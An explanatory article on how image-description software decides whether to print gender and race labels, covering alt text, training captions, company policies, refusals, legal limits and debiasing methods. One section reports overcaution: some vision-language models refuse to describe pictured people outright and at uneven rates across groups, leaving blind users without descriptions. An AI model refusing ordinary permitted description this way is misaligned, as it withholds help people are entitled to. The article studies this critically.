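# Gender and Race Labels in Automated Image Captions: Omission, Mistagging and Essentialising

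## How software writes descriptions of people, and whom they affect

Automated image description is the use of software to describe pictures in words. Its makers most often mention blind and low-vision readers, but search engines and photo libraries also use the output. When a picture shows a person, the software may print a demographic label, which places the person in a social category such as gender, race or ethnicity (for example, "a woman" or "a Black man"). It may instead print only "a person". Companies have made different choices about these labels, and people disagree about which choice is right.

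### Alt text and its readers

Many of these descriptions are used as alt text, which is text attached to an image on a web page. A screen reader, the program that many blind people use to operate a computer or phone, speaks the alt text aloud or sends it to a Braille display. *Images Tutorial*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, leaves the wording to the page's author because the right wording depends on the image's purpose on the page. The exact type of a bird, for example, may matter much more on a website about birds than on one about parks.

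Website authors often leave images without alt text. WebAIM (2025), an American web-accessibility organisation, ran automated checks on the home pages of a million popular sites and found no alt text on 18.5% of the images. Some of the remaining images had only a file name or the word "image", so a visitor could expect missing, questionable or repetitive text on nearly a third of all images. Missing alt text still affected over half of the home pages in the next edition, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of that edition.

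Software now fills much of this gap. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), which drew 1,780 responses in July and August 2026, 60.1% of respondents said they commonly use AI to generate image descriptions. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not hold for all screen reader users, but a separate survey also found widespread use. In *Innovation for Access*, a report from the American Foundation for the Blind, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) found that 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI visual description. Of those users, 78% used it on photos and 51% used it at least once a day.

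### Where the word "woman" comes from

Suppose a photograph shows someone with shoulder-length dark hair standing at a bus stop in a yellow raincoat, holding a skateboard. Three kinds of software might describe it.

A tagger assigns words or short phrases from a fixed list. It gives each tag a score and shows the tags whose scores pass a set minimum, called the confidence threshold. For this photograph, the output might be "person, skateboard, outdoor". The tag "woman" can appear only if the developers put it on the list, so they can easily find and remove it. In 2020, VentureBeat reported, Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision tagger, which then returned "person" instead. Facebook's automatic alt text, launched in 2016, also began as a tagger.

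*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines tagging as describing an image's salient aspects. But many taggers simply return the tags with the highest confidence, according to *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022). The paper cites a Google tool that was described as reporting relevance and confidence separately but gave the same number for both. A tag such as "woman" can therefore look like a judgement that gender matters in the picture, when it may appear only because the model had high confidence in it.

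A captioner writes a whole sentence, with an open vocabulary, so there is no short list from which a developer could strike a word. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, set out an early and influential version. One neural network turns the image into numbers and a second turns the numbers into a sentence, one word at a time. Training adjusts both networks so that the descriptions humans wrote for the training images become as probable as possible. For an image I and a human description S, made up of the words S₀ to S_N, the quantity to maximise is

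log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum measures the probability the model gave to the human's next word, given the picture and the words so far. The model learns to write "woman" where the humans did.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes the collection of one of the standard training sets, which has five captions for each training image. Crowd workers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the captions. They were told, among other things, to describe all the important parts of the scene, to leave out unimportant details and not to give anyone a proper name. The instructions contained no rule about gender, race or age, so the workers largely decided for themselves whether to mention them. One published caption begins "The man at bat readies to swing at the pitch" and goes on to mention an umpire, whose gender it doesn't give.

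Suppose that five such workers caption the photograph at the bus stop, and that three begin with "A woman" and two with "A person". From this picture alone, the model does best by giving "woman" a probability of 3/5 after "A", and "person" 2/5. But captioners don't usually draw words at random in these proportions. The one built by Vinyals and colleagues kept the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step and printed the best one at the end. A procedure like that can produce "woman" every time, even though only three of the five workers wrote it.

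The model also draws on patterns learned from many thousands of pictures, so its caption depends on the skateboard as well as the hair. Mozilla's *Help us improve our alt text generation model*, a post about the captioner in Firefox, notes that the human captions in the training data almost always described a person on a skateboard as a man. A captioner trained on those captions might well caption this photograph "A man holding a skateboard".

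Mozilla responded by rewriting the training captions. *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), a post by the developer who built the Firefox feature's backend, gives before-and-after figures for Flickr30k, another standard collection. Mentions of gender fell from 67% of the samples to 0%, and mentions of race or ethnicity from 27% to 1%. Mentions of age fell only from 19% to 17%, largely because age is often visually relevant, for example in pictures of children. These figures are for the training captions, not the finished model's output, but a sample caption in Mozilla's *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024) also leaves out gender, race and age: "A person is standing in front of a cake with candles."

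Wang and colleagues also examined Conceptual Captions, a training set that doesn't rely on paid workers for its captions. It pairs 3.3 million web images with the alt text already on their pages. A model trained on it learned the word "woman" from people who described earlier pictures for their websites, possibly with a particular reader in mind.

Developers can also change the output without changing the training. Microsoft offers a captioner that uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, with a setting that replaces these words with "person". Its documentation shows the sample caption "a man pointing at a screen" with a confidence of about 0.49. That number applies to the whole sentence, so a developer can't use it to determine the confidence for "man" alone.

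A vision-language model takes both images and text and replies in text, so a user can ask a series of questions about a picture. Like a captioner, it learns from images paired with text and can learn to use the word "woman" from them. Developers later train it further on example answers or on people's ratings of its answers. If the examples favour "person", the model uses "woman" less often, even if the word was common in the original data.

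The prompt also affects whether a description mentions gender. Someone who asks the model to describe the photograph at the bus stop might get "a young woman in a yellow raincoat". Someone who asks "What is she holding?" will probably get "She is holding a skateboard", because the question has already supplied the gender. A prompt can also keep gender out of the description. Mozilla used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to rewrite captions and remove demographic words that the pictures did not require.

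A blind person using a description app on a phone can ask a follow-up question. But Disability World (2026) reports that most web publishing systems now have an "auto alt-text" button, which sends the image to a vision-language model and inserts the reply directly into the page. People who later read that text had no part in writing the prompt and cannot see it.

### Appearance, perceived category, claimed category and printed word

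Suppose the person at the bus stop is a man. There are four things to distinguish, and much of the argument about labels goes wrong because people confuse them.

His appearance includes his hair, his raincoat and his build. An appearance description reports such features and names no social category. His perceived category is the gender or race that an observer assigns to him; perhaps most passers-by take him for a woman, and a few do not. The category he claims is "man". The word the system prints could be "woman", "man" or "person", depending on its label list, training captions, tuning and prompt.

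"Woman" would then match how most observers see the man but not how he identifies. "Man" would match how he identifies, but only by luck if the model generated it because of the skateboard. "Person" would fit both views and leave his gender unspecified.

The distinction matters when someone reports a system's accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared captions of different groups using annotations in which observers had recorded the perceived gender (male or female only) and skin tone of the largest person in each image. They warn that these annotations may not reflect how the people would identify themselves. Even if a captioner matched every gender annotation, its error rate for claimed gender would still be unknown. Microsoft's *Overview* of alt text generation uses self-identification as the standard when it warns developers of "embarrassing errors", such as the word "woman" for a male-identifying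 person.

The same distinction applies to race and ethnicity. Skin tone is part of how someone looks, while "Black" or "Latino" is a category that an observer may assign and the person may or may not claim. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) quotes the accessibility consultant Sina Bahram on museum practice. Bahram supports describing skin colour but opposes describing ethnicity, "because one can be seen, and the other one is inferred".

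### The photographed person, the reader and the uploader

Hanley and colleagues compared the alt text policies of Facebook and two museums. In Facebook's public statements, they found concerns about three parties whose interests sometimes differ.

The person in the photograph has usually not asked for a description and may never hear it. They have an interest in not being labelled falsely or insultingly, and perhaps in not being categorised by strangers at all. They also have an interest in privacy, most obviously where the software can recognise faces.

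People who rely on image descriptions generally cannot check them by looking. Facebook worried that a wrong tag might lead a blind user to make an inappropriate comment about a friend's photo. Errors do seem more likely to harm blind readers. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 21% of the blind and low-vision users of AI description said that its mistakes had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users, both with and without other disabilities. However, the two cases they quote involve tax forms and a medicine label, so the figure is evidence about dependence on descriptions in general, not about labels for people.

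People who upload a picture may feel some ownership over how others present it. Facebook considered asking uploaders to approve each description before blind users received it, but was concerned that this would create a lot of work for uploaders and make blind users feel indebted to them.

In the bus stop example, a blind reader may want the word "woman" in order to know what sighted people would make of the picture, but the man in the raincoat would object to it. If the uploader is a friend, they could quickly settle which word to use, but an automatic system does not consult them. These roles overlap on Facebook, where people are often both uploaders and readers and appear in one another's photographs, whereas museum visitors are almost always only readers. Fairness research may consider harms to only one group. Wang and colleagues, for example, name both the people in images and the people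 who receive the captions as stakeholders, but measure harms only to the people in the images.

### Five harms

A label can also affect people who are not in the photograph. Katzman and colleagues use the term representational harm for output that changes what people believe or feel about a social group, and so changes the group's standing in society. They contrast it with allocational harm, where a system unfairly deprives people of something like a job or a loan. Wang and colleagues take five types of harm from their work:

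- Denying self-identification: the system imposes a category on people without their consent, and sometimes without their knowledge.
- Reifying: the system presents the link between a visible trait and a social group as natural, when it is historical and cultural, for example by treating long hair as a sign of being a woman.
- Stereotyping: the system repeats an oversimplified belief that helps to keep a group in a lower position, as some taggers do when they apply "nurse" to pictures of female doctors.
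- Erasing: the system fails to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group, as when it has tags for Christian objects and none for a menorah.
- Demeaning: the system casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect, as Google Photos did when it applied the tag "gorillas" to a picture of Black people.

Katzman and colleagues count only the last four as representational harms. They treat the denial of self-identification separately because it harms a particular individual, whereas the others affect everyone in the group. They add that when a system systematically denies people self-identification across many photographs, it can also cause all four group harms.

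## What systems leave out, and the reasons given

A company that wants to avoid these harms has to write rules that software can follow, such as a list of barred words or a minimum score. Facebook has never published its full rules for describing people, but researchers have worked out many of them.

### Facebook's 97 concepts

When Facebook launched automatic alt text in 2016, its engineers thought that automatic captioners were not yet accurate enough. They built a tagger instead, and called the words on its list "concepts". The team described the design in *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), and Hanley and colleagues later used that paper, company posts and press coverage to reconstruct Facebook's policy. They studied what Facebook had stated in public and did not test the system.

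The team started with 200,000 randomly selected public photos. Thirty annotators chose three to ten prominent concepts for each photo they reviewed. The team took the 200 most frequent concepts as candidates and removed 103, leaving 97.

The team dropped some candidates, such as "landmark", because they would be hard for an algorithm to learn, and others, such as "young" and "happy", because it considered them fuzzy and dependent on context. It also blocklisted concepts associated with personal identity, which means the system may not use them at any level of confidence. These included "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy", because "gender identification is more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than what a photo may show. Only frequent concepts became candidates, so the annotators had evidently thought gender worth mentioning in many photos.

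The final list still contained hints about gender. Facebook's *Under the hood*, the engineers' launch post, gives "beard" and "jewelry" as examples of concepts the system could output. "Baby" and "child" stayed on the list, although "young" did not. Hanley and colleagues suggest that people agree more readily about who is a baby than about who is young.

A concept on the list also had to pass a confidence threshold. Hanley and colleagues put the usual minimum at about 80% confidence, with 98% for a few sensitive concepts. The launch post gives similar numbers (0.8, and as high as 0.99) but calls them precision, which is a different quantity. Confidence is the model's score for one tag on one photo. Precision is calculated over many photos:

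precision = correct tags shown / all tags shown

If the system tags 1,000 photos "child", 200 of those tags are wrong at a precision of 0.8, compared with 20 at 0.98. Engineers can usually raise a tag's precision by raising its confidence threshold, which removes mostly doubtful tags but also some correct ones. With its thresholds in place, Facebook could find at least one concept in just over half of the photos on the site.

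The team accepted this drawback because of what blind participants told them in interviews. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, concluded that wrong information about a picture can often be worse than missing information. In their example, the system tags a small woman as a child, and a blind user who knows that their friend has no children might then leave an embarrassing comment.

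Facebook's public statements about gender are not quite consistent. Popular Science's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Translate Facebook Photos For The Blind*, published on launch day, reported that the algorithm had to be much more certain about something like gender than about pizza, which implies a high threshold for gender. But the team also said that the gender words were not on the list, so no threshold would have affected them. Perhaps the policy changed, or gender was only an illustration.

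Facebook's policy on race is even less clear. A Facebook representative told a reporter that sensitive cases, including ones involving race, would need much higher confidence. Hanley and colleagues infer that the system might print a race word if the model's confidence were high enough. However, they do not identify any race word among the 97 concepts, and the Facebook team's paper does not mention a policy on race or ethnicity. Perhaps no photo ever received such a tag.

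The software listed the remaining tags with people first, then objects, then the setting. For the man at the bus stop, a listener might have heard "Image may contain: one person, outdoor". The team also tried attaching the confidence score to each tag, but Schiller and Farivar's participants said this made the system feel ominous or robotic, and they believed it less. The team dropped the scores and relied on the words "may contain", so a listener couldn't tell a tag that had barely passed from one that was almost certain.

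In a two-week field trial, the team randomly assigned about 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, to have the feature or go without it. Among survey respondents, 42% of those with the feature said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photos were about, compared with 73% of those without it. In written suggestions, 26% asked for more detail about the people in the pictures. Facebook therefore knew that users wanted to know more about the people shown, though not necessarily their gender or race.

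The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet later called the feature "famously useless in the blind community". Her criticism doesn't contradict the trial, which compared the feature with having no description at all. The artist Lior Zalmanson made a similar criticism by running famous photographs through the software. It described a picture of President Kennedy's car in Dallas just before the assassination as "Ten people, car". The blocklist explains only a little of that failure, because the description would still have left out Kennedy if Facebook had allowed "man" and "woman".

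Facebook expanded the list to over 1,200 concepts in 2021. According to Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), the new model learned from billions of public Instagram images, using their hashtags instead of hand-made labels. The company again left out concepts that the model couldn't identify reliably. It also checked how its concepts performed across gender, skin tone and age. This check requires sorting test photos by those categories, so a company may classify people internally even if it never shows users the labels.

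Facebook did not say in the announcement whether gender words were still barred, and Hanley and colleagues found no comment on this elsewhere. By then the descriptions could also name people who had opted in to facial recognition. Facebook removed the names that November, when it cut back its use of the technology. Descriptions of photos then no longer gave blind readers a friend's name, which would have made a gender label mostly unnecessary.

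### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

In 2020, a Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company removed "man" and "woman" from its Cloud Vision labels because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and because the labels conflicted with its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

These reasons differ in whether better training data could address them. If a tagger makes more mistakes about some groups than others, which is one common sense of bias, better data may narrow the gap. But if appearance doesn't reveal gender at all, no amount of data will make the labels acceptable. Whether appearance reveals gender depends partly on whether "gender" means the category others perceive or the one a person claims.

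Google's change also had wider effects than Facebook's. Software developers use Cloud Vision's labels to sort images and train other models, so the word "person" went into photo archives and training sets as well as alt text. The spokesperson did not mention blind readers when explaining the change.

The change was narrower in another respect, because Google had no separate gender classifier to withdraw. VentureBeat reports that *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019), a comparison of commercial services, found no such classifier at Google, only the labels "man" and "woman". Scheuerman thought Google was trying to set itself apart from its competitors.

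Amazon kept its gender prediction. Hanley and colleagues report that, as of April 2021, its Rekognition service predicted male or female "based on the physical appearance of a face in a particular image". This wording suggests that Amazon was predicting a perceived category, which is consistent with Google's statement if Google meant the category a person claims. Amazon also warned customers not to use the service to classify individuals' gender, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

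Amazon's warning offers limited protection. Rekognition returns a prediction for each face, and Scheuerman objected that Amazon could not make customers follow its advice. Even a customer who wanted only totals, such as the proportion of women in a crowd, would miscount trans people and have no category for non-binary people.

Microsoft's policy has varied between its products. VentureBeat noted in 2020 that systems from companies like Microsoft could produce labels such as "waitress" and "military woman". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its face-analysis service that inferred gender, age and emotional state, along with attributes such as hair and makeup. It made an exception for controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its description app for blind people. Yet its captioner still uses gendered words unless a developer switches on the gender-neutral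 setting. Someone who hears the finished alt text on a website cannot change that setting.

### Refusals in vision-language models

Users can ask a vision-language model any question, so its developers have to decide which questions it should refuse as well as which words it should use unprompted. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains how OpenAI first approached this for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

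OpenAI tested whether the model could pick the right gender, race and age for people in public collections of face photos, with five options for each question. The model did about equally well on all three traits. OpenAI still trained it to refuse most requests about sensitive traits, because even a model that performed equally well on every group could cause harm, depending on how people used it. OpenAI gave age and race as examples of sensitive traits but did not say whether gender was one.

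OpenAI also intended GPT-4V to refuse requests for what it calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and the user's text do not support. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused all such requests. One example is the question "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person. OpenAI objected to guessing the job but did not comment on the word "she" in the question.

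OpenAI planned an exception for Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people. Its Be My AI feature ran on GPT-4V, and testers had repeatedly asked it to describe faces and other visible characteristics. OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the product describe people without naming them. Like Microsoft's exception for Seeing AI, this makes the rule depend on the reader's needs as well as the photograph.

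In 2023, OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect" and left open whether models should be allowed to infer gender or race from images, and whether blind people should receive special consideration. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for a later model, again lists ungrounded inference among the risks the company evaluated.

Tests published in 2026 found no common practice among models. *VISTA* (2026) gives refusal rates for six models from 2023 and 2024 when asked about pictured people. Four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any demographic group. The other two refused often, and at different rates for different groups:

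| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

Qwen2-VL mostly replied that people should not make judgements from appearance. Phi-3.5-Vision more often refused outright, with replies such as "I cannot describe this person." A blind user who received that reply would not be told about the raincoat and the skateboard, or the person's gender. Both models refused questions about Asian people most often, so refusing did not make them treat groups alike.

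Refusals can also depend on the task. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested a Gemini model and a GPT model on photos of faces. Both consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight, and they refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But both complied with requests to alter a photo so that the person looked "gay" or "straight". A model may therefore refuse to assign someone to a category and still produce a picture of what members of that category supposedly look like. The experiment concerned sexual orientation, so it doesn't show how the models handle gender or race.

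### Five ways to leave out a word

The companies have used several techniques to leave out demographic labels, and a reader would notice different gaps with each.

A blocklist works best on a tagger, because a tagger has a short vocabulary. Even then, developers who block "woman" must find every other word that implies gender, such as "waitress", "bride" or "mother", and decide whether to block each one. The system then applies the blocklist to every picture, including a photograph of a women's suffrage march.

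With a confidence threshold, software uses a gender label only when the model's score is high enough. Suppose two women are waiting at a bus stop. One has long hair and a dress, and the model gives her a score of 0.99 for "woman". The other has cropped hair and overalls, and scores 0.90. With a threshold of 0.98, the software would describe them as "a woman" and "a person". The threshold may prevent many errors, but it withholds the gender label from women who look less like the women in the training data. It also can't correct for training labels that record perceived gender, since a score of 0.99 is then only a strong prediction that an annotator would say "woman".

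Neutral replacement swaps a gendered word for one such as "person". Google applied it to tags, and Microsoft offers it for whole sentences, though customers can turn it off for projects where gender matters. Sentences are harder to make neutral than tags. If the software changed only the nouns, "a man tying his shoe" would become "a person tying his shoe", and "his" would still indicate gender. Changing "boy" to "person" would also hide the fact that the picture shows a child.

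Developers can instead make the training captions gender-neutral, as Mozilla did for Firefox. The model is then trained on few or no examples of "man" or "woman" and is unlikely to produce either word. This also deals with pronouns and awkward phrasing, provided that whoever rewrites the captions catches them. But a developer who later wants gender in some captions can't restore it with a setting and would need to train the model again.

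Tuning a model to avoid or refuse certain requests is the most flexible technique, because it can cover questions that nobody wrote down in advance, though not necessarily reliably. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) describes a test of SAFESTEER, a refusal method for image software that users direct with a phrase such as "the man" or "the person with glasses". Its developers trained it to accept such phrases and to refuse phrases about things they considered impossible to see, including religion, nationality, migration status and gender identity.

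The developers then tested the model on 4,317 real photographs. It refused 99.7% of the time for identity words used in its refusal training and 62.0% of the time for three related words that the developers had held back. For eight entirely new words, including "the Mexican", "the Chinese person" and "the African", it refused only 12.5% of the time. It refused permitted phrases 1.2% of the time.

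The method generalised to some extent: a random phrase from the eight new identity phrases gets a higher refusal score than a random permitted phrase about 87% of the time. But most of the new identity phrases scored below the cut-off of 0.5. The developers could catch more of them by lowering the cut-off, but this would also refuse more permitted phrases. They also had to decide before training what counts as visible. They counted "the man" as visible, which conflicts with Google's 2020 statement.

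### The European ban on inferring race

The law may now give companies another reason to omit some labels. Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain systems that sort people by their biometric data. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, a help page for customers, describes this as a ban on using such data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophical outlook, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The list does not include gender, so this ban does not stop a captioner from writing "a woman".

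The phrase "a Black man" is a harder case. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images as an example. A captioner that processes a face and outputs a race word seems to infer race from such data. But the Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose of assigning people to categories, and an ordinary captioner is meant to describe a scene. The model may also have relied on a caption, a flag or clothing in the picture, none of which is a bodily feature.

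The definition exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A captioner might meet the first condition, but it can work without race words, so it would probably fail the second. The wording of the ban leaves unclear whether it covers ordinary captioning. A cautious company could avoid the question by describing skin tone or by saying nothing about race.

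The ban can't explain the policies that Facebook and Google adopted years earlier. Facebook's policy took the opposite approach, barring gender words outright, while a representative suggested that race words might appear at high confidence.

### Accuracy, visibility and salience

Hanley and colleagues sort the reasons for leaving out a label into three kinds. They warn companies not to confuse the three, because an answer to one may not address the others.

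A label is technically accurate if it is the one the model's developers would count as correct. Facebook's thresholds address this, as does its 2021 decision to include only concepts that its models could identify reliably. Objections based on accuracy weaken as models improve, so someone who opposes the tag "woman" only because the software often misapplies it should accept the tag once such errors are rare.

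Other objections concern the social categories themselves. Hanley and colleagues argue that categories such as race and gender have no fixed boundaries, because their meanings vary with history and place. Separately, they argue that even a category with clear boundaries may not be visible in a photograph, as with many disabilities. Facebook gives both reasons for its gender policy, saying that gender depends on culture and that there is more to it than a photo may show. Raising the confidence threshold solves neither problem, because a model can be 99% confident in a label that the photo can't establish.

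A label is salient if it is worth mentioning in this picture, to this reader. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair. A model can probably recognise most wheelchairs, and people broadly agree on what a wheelchair is and can see one in a photo, so the first two kinds of objection have little force. Mentioning the wheelchair may be essential in some pictures, but it may be out of place if it draws attention to someone's disability in a picture about something else.

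Facebook did measure salience in one sense when it asked annotators for the most prominent concepts in each photo. But it used their answers to make a single list for the whole site, which could not distinguish photos where gender mattered from photos where it was incidental. Blocklists, thresholds and neutral training captions have the same limitation, because none of them depends on why someone posted the picture or who is asking about it. Suppose the man at the bus stop has entered "man" in his profile and the software copies the word from there. The label would be accurate and he would have chosen it himself, but if the photo is an advertisement for the raincoat, there may still be no reason to mention his gender.

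## How wrong and offensive labels arise

Inaccuracy is the easiest of these objections to measure, because researchers can compare the software's labels with labels that people gave. But an error count gives every mistake the same weight, even though some do much more harm than others.

### False, insulting and misapplied words

If software captions a woman on a snowboard "a man on a snowboard", the caption is false, but "man" is not an insult. A slur is offensive whoever it is applied to, so a model would be no less offensive if it applied slurs only to members of the groups they target. "Gorilla" is harmless in a caption for a zoo photograph but demeaning when software applies it to a person.

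The same wrong label can be more demeaning to some people than to others. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that a Berlin lawyer found pictures of Black people under the label "Animal" on an iPhone. A white colleague of his had seen the same label on pictures of her children. An accuracy test would score the two mistakes identically, even though only the label on Black people repeats an old racist comparison.

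Developers need different remedies for these problems. Better training data should reduce false labels. Developers can remove slurs from a tagger's list without losing any useful words. "Gorilla" is harder to handle because people do photograph gorillas. A developer could block the word only when the software detects a person in the picture, but software that mistakes a man for an animal may not detect a person, so the rule could fail in the case it was written for.

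### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015 with software that tagged users' pictures automatically. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that it had tagged photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". The Google executive Yonatan Zunger replied that this was "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Zunger also said the app had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder*. He said Google was working on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on "words to be careful about in photos of people".

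Two former employees later told The New York Times that the error arose because Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training data and had asked too few employees to try the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

Google's immediate remedy was to block the word, and it left the block in place after the emergency had passed. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

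By 2023 those two had also stopped working. The New York Times searched a smaller set of 44 images and found that Google Photos could identify most animals but no primates except lemurs. Apple's app behaved similarly. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who studies such systems, speculated that both companies could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations.

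Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label, at least for a while. She weighed how rarely anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of a wrong label. That reasoning is sound for gorillas but doesn't apply directly to "woman". Photo collections contain far more women than gorillas, so blocking "woman" removes much more information, and a mistaken "woman" is usually less insulting.

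WIRED also searched for people in more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people, correctly sorted by gender but not by race. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. The app was therefore sorting people by gender in 2018, two years before Google removed gender labels from Cloud Vision, though most searches by race failed.

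### The person categories in ImageNet

"Gorilla" was an ordinary word that the software misapplied, but ImageNet's labels included slurs from the start. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures that researchers began publishing in 2009. Its builders took their categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They searched the web for pictures matching each noun and paid crowd workers to confirm the matches.

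WordNet contains insults because English does, and it also contains nouns for things that no photograph can show, such as a person's debts or moral character. The crowd workers checked whether pictures matched categories that nobody had first vetted for sorting pictures of people. A worker who had to decide whether a stranger was a "loser" could judge only by pose, clothes and expression.

The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought ImageNet's offensive labels for people to wide attention in their essay *Excavating AI* (2019). The categories included "bad person" and "kleptomaniac", and a picture of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser". Crawford and Paglen also launched ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled visitors' photographs using a model trained on the person categories. Some visitors got racist or misogynistic labels.

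In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, described a clean-up of ImageNet's 2,832 person categories. Annotators marked the categories that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or in some contexts, such as labels for sexual orientation. The team removed these 1,593 categories. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining word called up a mental image, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 categories scored 4 or more.

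Over half of the categories failed because they could offend. More surprisingly, 87% of the 1,239 that passed then failed a second filter because people couldn't readily picture them. This filter checks words rather than photographs. "Bride" is easy to picture, but a model can still apply it to a woman in a white dress who isn't getting married.

Most models trained on ImageNet did not learn these labels, because most researchers used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: baseball player, scuba diver and bridegroom. Developers of captioning models have no such list of categories from which to remove offensive labels.

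### Guessing from the surroundings

Captioners often get a person's gender wrong because of other things in the picture. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied this in a *Show and Tell*-type captioner trained on the COCO captions. When human captions mentioned a person with a motorcycle, they used a male word 40% of the time, while the captioner did so 81% of the time. A captioner that always prints the most likely word, as in the bus stop example, can exaggerate a tendency in this way.

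The human captions contributed to the problem because annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder even when nothing in the picture showed the person's gender.

Burns and colleagues' remedy, Equalizer, adds two terms to the loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Both terms depend on outlines of the people in the training pictures. To compute the Appearance Confusion Loss, they fill in each person's outline with a flat average colour, so that only the surroundings remain. When the next word in the human caption is "man" or "woman", the loss is

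| p("woman" | masked picture) − p("man" | masked picture) |

where both probabilities also depend on the words so far. The loss is zero when the two are equal. If the model sees a kitchen with a grey shape in it and gives "woman" 0.5 and "man" 0.2, the loss is 0.3.

The Confident Loss uses the unmasked picture. If the human caption has "woman", the loss is

p("man" | picture) / (p("woman" | picture) + ε)

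where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For "man" the two words swap places. Suppose the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The loss is about 0.4, and it would be 2.5 if the first two figures were reversed. A model that gave "person" 0.94, "woman" 0.05 and "man" 0.01 would do better still, at 0.2. The term therefore rewards a model for telling the two words apart without forcing it to print either.

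Training minimises the sum of the usual captioning loss, the Confident Loss and ten times the Appearance Confusion Loss. The results below come from pictures whose human captions mentioned only a man or only a woman, so "wrong" means that the software's label differed from the gender annotators perceived.

| Captioner | Pictures of | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
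| Ordinary training | Women | 46.28% | 34.11% | 19.61% |
| Ordinary training | Men | 75.05% | 4.23% | 20.72% |
| Equalizer | Women | 57.38% | 12.99% | 29.63% |
| Equalizer | Men | 59.02% | 4.61% | 36.37% |

The error rate for women fell by 21 percentage points. About half of that reduction came from correct labels and half from neutral words. The error rate for men hardly changed, but the captioner replaced many correct uses of "man" with words like "person". A simpler remedy is to show the model equal numbers of men and women during training, but this doesn't balance how often each appears in particular scenes, such as in kitchens or with motorcycles. It left the error rate for women at 33.80%.

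Equalizer did not eliminate guesses about gender. When Burns and colleagues blanked out the people in the test pictures, the model still produced about twice as many captions with male words as with female ones. They also note that it can use clothing such as dresses as evidence of gender, which may not be appropriate for every application.

### Subtracting gender inside the model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, pursue the same aim in vision-language models, without any retraining. Such a model converts the picture and the prompt into long lists of numbers before it writes anything. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that matched in everything except the person's gender and subtracted one member's numbers from the other's. The differences had a few main directions in common. If h is a list of numbers and u is one of these directions, scaled to length one,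 then

h′ = h − (u · h)u

removes the part of h that lies along u and leaves the rest alone.

Doing this to every picture would also suppress gender where it is obvious. BioPro therefore subtracts only when the numbers do not lie far along the main gender direction. Lin and colleagues found that numbers far along this direction are more common in pictures where gender is clear.

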